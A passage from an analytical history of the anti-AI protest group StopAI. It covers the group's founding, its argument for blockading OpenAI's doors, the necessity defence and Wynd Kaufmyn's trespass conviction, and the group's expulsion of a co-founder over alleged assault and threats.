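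These accounts can all be true. Two members could ask to block a door, be refused, and become unwelcome when they persisted. It is less clear what Elmore expelled Kirchner from, since PauseAI had treated No AGI as a separate partner in February. She may have meant that she barred both men from her group's protests and planning. She was speaking days after an attack on Altman's home, while reporters were asking about her group's links to the suspect, so she had good reason to describe the break as firmly as possible.

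The PauseAI US statement mentions activists "chaining themselves to the doors of OpenAI" as an example of what its leaders had refused to allow. StopAI chained OpenAI's doors shut in February 2025. The founders may have proposed something similar a year earlier, or PauseAI US may have used this later event to illustrate the earlier dispute.

The two groups' supporters still moved in the same circles. In December 2024 the host of *For Humanity* released a documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, which Weiss-Blatt says he made with StopAI. Elmore also appears in it, holding a sign that reads "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", a view StopAI shared.

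### Dating the start

StopAI's name may go back to April 2024. A footnote in the group's programme links to a post by its account on X, and the post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to 28 April 2024. If the account already had its present name, StopAI existed in some form eleven weeks after the joint protest. But users can rename X accounts and keep their old posts, so the link is only suggestive. The founding most likely took place between late April and early September, and no later than 12 September, the date of the first blockade.

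The founders' movements are consistent with this. KQED says Kirchner moved from Seattle in 2024 to found StopAI, although he was already protesting in San Francisco that February. Reichstadter says he moved in 2024, which Weiss-Blatt supports, while Zhou gives 2022. The later date also fits Reichstadter's motives better. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so if he had moved that year, he would have had a month to become alarmed by it, leave a twenty-year career and cross the country.

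### Members and money

The new group had little money. It was not a registered nonprofit, and it once told a questioner on X, with an obscenity, that it was poor. The Register, a technology news site, reported four full-time members and about 15 volunteers, though those figures may describe 2025 better than the first few months. Few of the early members are known by name. Those who are include the founders, as well as Allen, Ellen and Jacob Freeman, whom police detained with Allen and Reichstadter at the February 2025 blockade.

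Kirchner and Reichstadter looked for support at other movements' protests. They met Wynd Kaufmyn at a demonstration for Palestine outside an air force base and told her about StopAI, and she began going to its meetings. Morgan gives the base as Andrews, near Washington, D.C., but Travis, about 50 miles from San Francisco, seems more likely.

Kaufmyn had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and had been a labour organiser there, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She first came to the Bay Area as a graduate student at Berkeley, attracted by its radical politics. At a press conference before a court hearing in November 2025, she said there were many reasons to worry about AI, but that she had learned from presentations that human survival was at stake and the danger was close,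 KQED reported. She told Morgan that "we have corporations running the world", describing the problem in terms neither founder had used in February 2024.

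## The case for blocking OpenAI's doors, and how it fared

By October 2024 StopAI had already blocked OpenAI twice, and it issued a short press release to announce a third attempt. A colleague of Remmelt Ellen wrote the release. Ellen, speaking as an organiser, published a commentary on it in which he defended the plan and disagreed with several of the claims behind it. Put together, their argument for breaking the law runs roughly like this:

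1. AGI would almost certainly cause human extinction.
2. It may arrive very soon.
3. Most Americans want regulators to prevent it, and the government ignores them.
4. Lawful protest is too slow.
5. A few people who keep blocking doors could stop it.
6. The law would excuse them.

### Near-certain extinction

The release put the probability that AGI would cause extinction above 99 per cent. Its reason was that nobody can prove by experiment or mathematics that an AGI will never want something fatal to people. Ellen admitted that this was a "reasoning leap". A lack of proof that AGI is safe does not make it 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, so he offered a longer argument.

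Ellen wrote that complex machinery eventually fails in ways its engineers did not foresee. An AGI that had taken over people's jobs and begun to manage their surroundings could fail lethally, and the risk would build up for as long as it kept running. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving *n* years is 0.99^*n*, which drops below 1 per cent after about 459 years. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, this takes about 4,600 years. Ellen's figure could therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to the risk over the next decade. It also holds only if the yearly risk does not shrink quickly. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would never reach 2 per cent.

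Ellen thought the risk would not shrink, because an AGI would evolve. Its hardware and code would vary slightly as machines copied and rebuilt them, and the variants that were best at getting themselves maintained and reproduced would spread. Making and running the hardware can require temperatures and chemicals that kill people. Over time the machines would reshape the environment to suit themselves, whatever goals their designers had chosen, and no control system could correct all the effects.

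But this kind of selection requires copying errors to accumulate, and engineers can compare a digital copy with the original and discard it if it differs. Ellen replied that control has fundamental limits. That may be true, but imperfect control could still keep the risk very low for a very long time. His fallback position, that nobody should build AGI if nobody can show that the long-term risk is below some tiny threshold, is easier to defend. This precautionary argument does not depend on the 99 per cent figure.

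The release also said that experts gave a 14 to 30 per cent chance of extinction, and Ellen pointed out that the range mixed two kinds of average from two surveys. The 14 per cent comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. They asked some of the researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4 per cent and the median, or middle answer, was 5 per cent. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 52 per cent, their median is 5 and their mean is 14.

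The 30 per cent is the median from a 2021 survey that Rob Bensinger sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. Using medians for both surveys would give a range of 5 to 30 per cent. Ellen added that the smaller survey had a self-selection problem, since people who work on AI risk are likely to think it serious. Bensinger had also asked about a future drastically worse than it could have been, which need not mean extinction.

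Neither survey comes close to 99 per cent. A reader of Ellen's commentary objected that only a "fringe minority" believe that figure, even among people worried about AI, and that StopAI would look like a group of cranks. Ellen's colleague thought experts understated the danger because they did not want to believe their profession would end the world. Ellen answered that they might as easily overstate it, having spent decades in a field whose researchers had promised powerful AI since 1956. Another reader observed that Extinction Rebellion had done well without much scientific support for its talk of extinction. Success with publicity does not make the 99 per cent figure more accurate, however, and Ellen broadly accepted the criticism of the release.

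### How soon, and who wants it stopped

The release said that some experts expected AGI that same year. Ellen wrote that this "makes no sense in my opinion". AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, could improve rapidly because it practised on a simulated 19-by-19 board, whereas an AGI would have to learn its way around a much larger and messier world. He was right about 2024, but others in the movement still thought very little time was left. Kaufmyn told KQED in late 2025 that StopAI saw a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". In August 2026 Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that many companies aimed to automate AI research within a couple of years or even months.

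The release's evidence of public support was the poll in which 63 per cent of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. Ellen doubted that most of them felt strongly about it yet, because answering a poll commits nobody to anything. It is harder to judge whether the government was ignoring the public. Ordinary politics had got a safety bill, SB 1047, through both chambers of California's legislature. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophe, though it fell far short of a ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, five days after StopAI's second blockade.

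StopAI implied, but did not argue at length, that lawful protest was too slow. Ellen complained that people who worried everyone could die soon were "standing on the sidelines". Two years later, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) found that there was still a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates thought the problem was and how open they were to drastic measures. Some may lack nerve, while others may share the fear but doubt that sitting in front of a door would help.

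### What the blockades did

StopAI claimed it could "very easily" stop AGI if a small group repeatedly barricaded AI offices and data centres. Ellen, more modestly, called the sit-ins a way to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and to attract attention. He thought that stopping AI would take many communities acting together to restrict its data, labour, uses and hardware. His view is more plausible, because programmers who can't get into the office can work at home, and the computers that train the models are elsewhere. OpenAI trained GPT-4, for example, in Microsoft data centres in Iowa.

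After blocking the road outside OpenAI on 12 September and the entrance on 24 September, the group announced a sit-in for noon on 21 October at the gate of 575 Florida Street. Members planned to get arrested, return after their release and keep blocking the gate until a court held them in jail to await trial. Police arrested members over the 2024 protests, though it is unclear how many on each date. Ellen described the early response as "catch and release". Prosecutors later brought charges, but the founders were free to go back to OpenAI's doors the following February. The company had meanwhile announced a new model, o3.

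The February 2025 blockade, which led to the only known trial, was even less of an obstacle because it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, KQED reports. Reichstadter judged the campaign by publicity and said the blockades had "gotten attention around the world". The blockades did get some attention, especially in November 2025, when a member of the defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. But when Kaufmyn's trial opened the next year, Gazetteer SF reported in *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* that it was the only news outlet to come to StopAI's press conference in response to the group's emailed release.

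### The plan to win in court

StopAI intended to plead necessity, the argument that a minor crime was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater, imminent harm. Ellen wrote that if this worked, the group might be able to block AI offices and data centres "to our heart's content".

A former appellate law clerk who read this objected that an acquittal in a trial court generally does not bind other courts, and that no higher court would review it because prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. StopAI could therefore win its case without getting the general permission it wanted. The clerk added that police could still remove the protesters and that OpenAI could sue them for damages. Ellen replied that he too had doubted the group would get "a free pass every time", and that he accepted removal by the police as part of protesting. He had not thought about a lawsuit, but noted that Kirchner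 had no money to lose and that a civil case might let the group air its accusations against OpenAI.

California's standard jury instruction sets out six things a defendant must prove, each as more likely than not:

| The defendant must prove that | StopAI's argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| They acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | OpenAI may soon build something that kills everyone | Nobody knows when this would happen, or whether it would |
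| They had no adequate legal alternative | Lawful campaigning is too slow | They could lobby, sue or protest on the pavement |
| Their act did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided | A blocked door is trivial beside extinction | Little, if the danger is real |
| They believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm | Members risk jail for this belief | Belief in the danger is not belief that a chain on a door would avert it |
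| A reasonable person would have believed the same | Eminent scientists warn of extinction | Few of those scientists conclude that people should block doors |
| They did not substantially contribute to the emergency | StopAI does not build AI | None |

Ellen's argument fits the emergency requirement especially poorly, because a risk that adds up over centuries is not an emergency. He seems to have seen this, since he wanted members to testify about "imminent harms (not just extinction risk)" and listed OpenAI's use of other people's texts and images, its energy consumption, disinformation and deepfakes. These harms were already happening, but people can fight them by lawful means, such as copyright suits, and a sit-in does not prevent any of them.

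Ellen acknowledged that climate activists had used the defence with "mixed results". In Washington State, a judge first let five people on trial for blocking an oil train use it, then kept the jury from considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Historic Test for Climate Defenders Dealt Legal Blow* (2016). The jury acquitted them of obstructing the train but convicted them of trespass. Two years later, a Boston judge accepted the necessity defence from 13 people who had blocked work on a gas pipeline, but prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions.

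California law became less favourable to the necessity defence shortly before Kaufmyn's conviction. On 30 April 2026 the appeal court whose district includes San Francisco ruled against a co-founder of Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group that had entered poultry farms. Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that the activists' long preparations counted against them. They had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained volunteers, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden emergency. StopAI had also planned ahead, publishing the date, hour and address of its October sit-in beforehand.

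The same ruling left protesters one possible defense to a charge of trespass with intent to interfere with a business. The charge requires a specific intent, and the court held that a defendant may lack it if they honestly believed, even wrongly, that necessity made the trespass lawful. Kaufmyn faced this charge, but it is unclear whether her lawyer tried this argument.

### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Altman to testify about the dangers of AI. In November 2025 Judge Maria Evangelista left the dispute over the subpoena to the trial judge, and a court quashed the subpoena in December, Gazetteer SF reports. Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defence.

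Prosecutors described a short confrontation on Third Street on 22 February 2025. The protesters locked a chain across the front door and sat down, and OpenAI called 911. Officers told them that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused. Police cited them and cut the chain. As the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) records, the jury convicted Kaufmyn on four charges:

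- interfering with a business;
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
- unlawful assembly;
- refusing to disperse.

She was convicted, but it is unclear whether the judge let the jury consider the necessity defence. An Israeli report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) ("The first in the world"), says the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that they heard the argument in some form. The prosecutors' account does not mention it.

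Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and guessed she would get about 30 days. The court gave her 14, of which she expected to serve about half, and she began the term on 14 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026). Several outlets called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI, but Reichstadter had been held without bond in San Francisco County Jail the previous December for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn may be the first to serve a sentence for such a protest. Speaking from jail to Democracy Now!, she warned that AI might kill everyone but spent more time on surveillance, lost jobs and the use of AI in Gaza.

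The outcome of Reichstadter's case is unknown, but he was out of custody by May 2026, when he climbed the bridge in Washington again. It is unclear whether Derek Allen is a defendant, because Weiss-Blatt lists him as one while KQED names only Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. No verdict is known for any of the 2024 blockades.

### Nonviolence and Kirchner's expulsion

StopAI promised to protest peacefully, and its blockades seem to have been peaceful. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said that Kaufmyn's jury had rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end", but her office's account of the protest mentions no injury, threat or fight. In California, two or more people can form an unlawful assembly by gathering to commit an unlawful act, so the convictions do not imply violence.

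The serious doubt about StopAI's nonviolence arose inside the group. On 22 November 2025 StopAI announced that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member. The group said the attack and statements he had made had led to a "fear that he might procure a weapon" and use it against employees of AI companies. It expelled him but said its members still cared about him. KQED reports that the authorities believed he was behind the threats that led to OpenAI's lockdown the day before. Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest that same day because he had missed a court hearing, not because of the alleged assault. No court is known to have ruled on the assault or the threats. Kirchner disappeared, and nobody in StopAI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. At the press conference, Kaufmyn asked him on camera to get in touch.

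Critics such as Weiss-Blatt connect the episode to what the founders had been saying since 2024, including Kirchner's prediction that people would be dead "pretty soon". They argue that if people are told a company is about to kill everyone and peaceful politics has failed, some will conclude that violence is justified. StopAI and its allies did talk about self-defence. As he chained the doors in February 2025, Reichstadter said "We have a right to protect our own lives". David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". The law often lets people use force against someone who points a gun at them. Both men asked only for nonviolent action, so they must have had another reason to reject violence, either that it is morally wrong or that it would not work. Someone who thinks time has run out may find it easier to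 stop believing that violence would not work than to stop believing that it is wrong.

There are also strong arguments against blaming the rhetoric. People who sincerely believe in a danger have good reason to warn others of it, and movements against nuclear weapons and climate change have predicted catastrophe for decades while staying mostly peaceful. Nobody can infer from one man's alleged conduct that the group's predictions caused it, and StopAI itself publicised the allegation. The 99 per cent figure is harder to defend. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would be alarming enough to justify a campaign, and it would give people more reason to think that patience might work.

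Reichstadter turned to hunger strikes, which risk only the striker's life. In 2025 he went without food for 30 days outside the offices of Anthropic, another AI company, demanding that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter stopped when, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". He left StopAI that year but cannot have broken with it completely. In November he stood outside the courthouse with Kaufmyn and told Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, that he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes", and in 2026 Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with the group. Pho reported that on 2 December 2026 another activist, 22-year-old Elliot Callender, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic.
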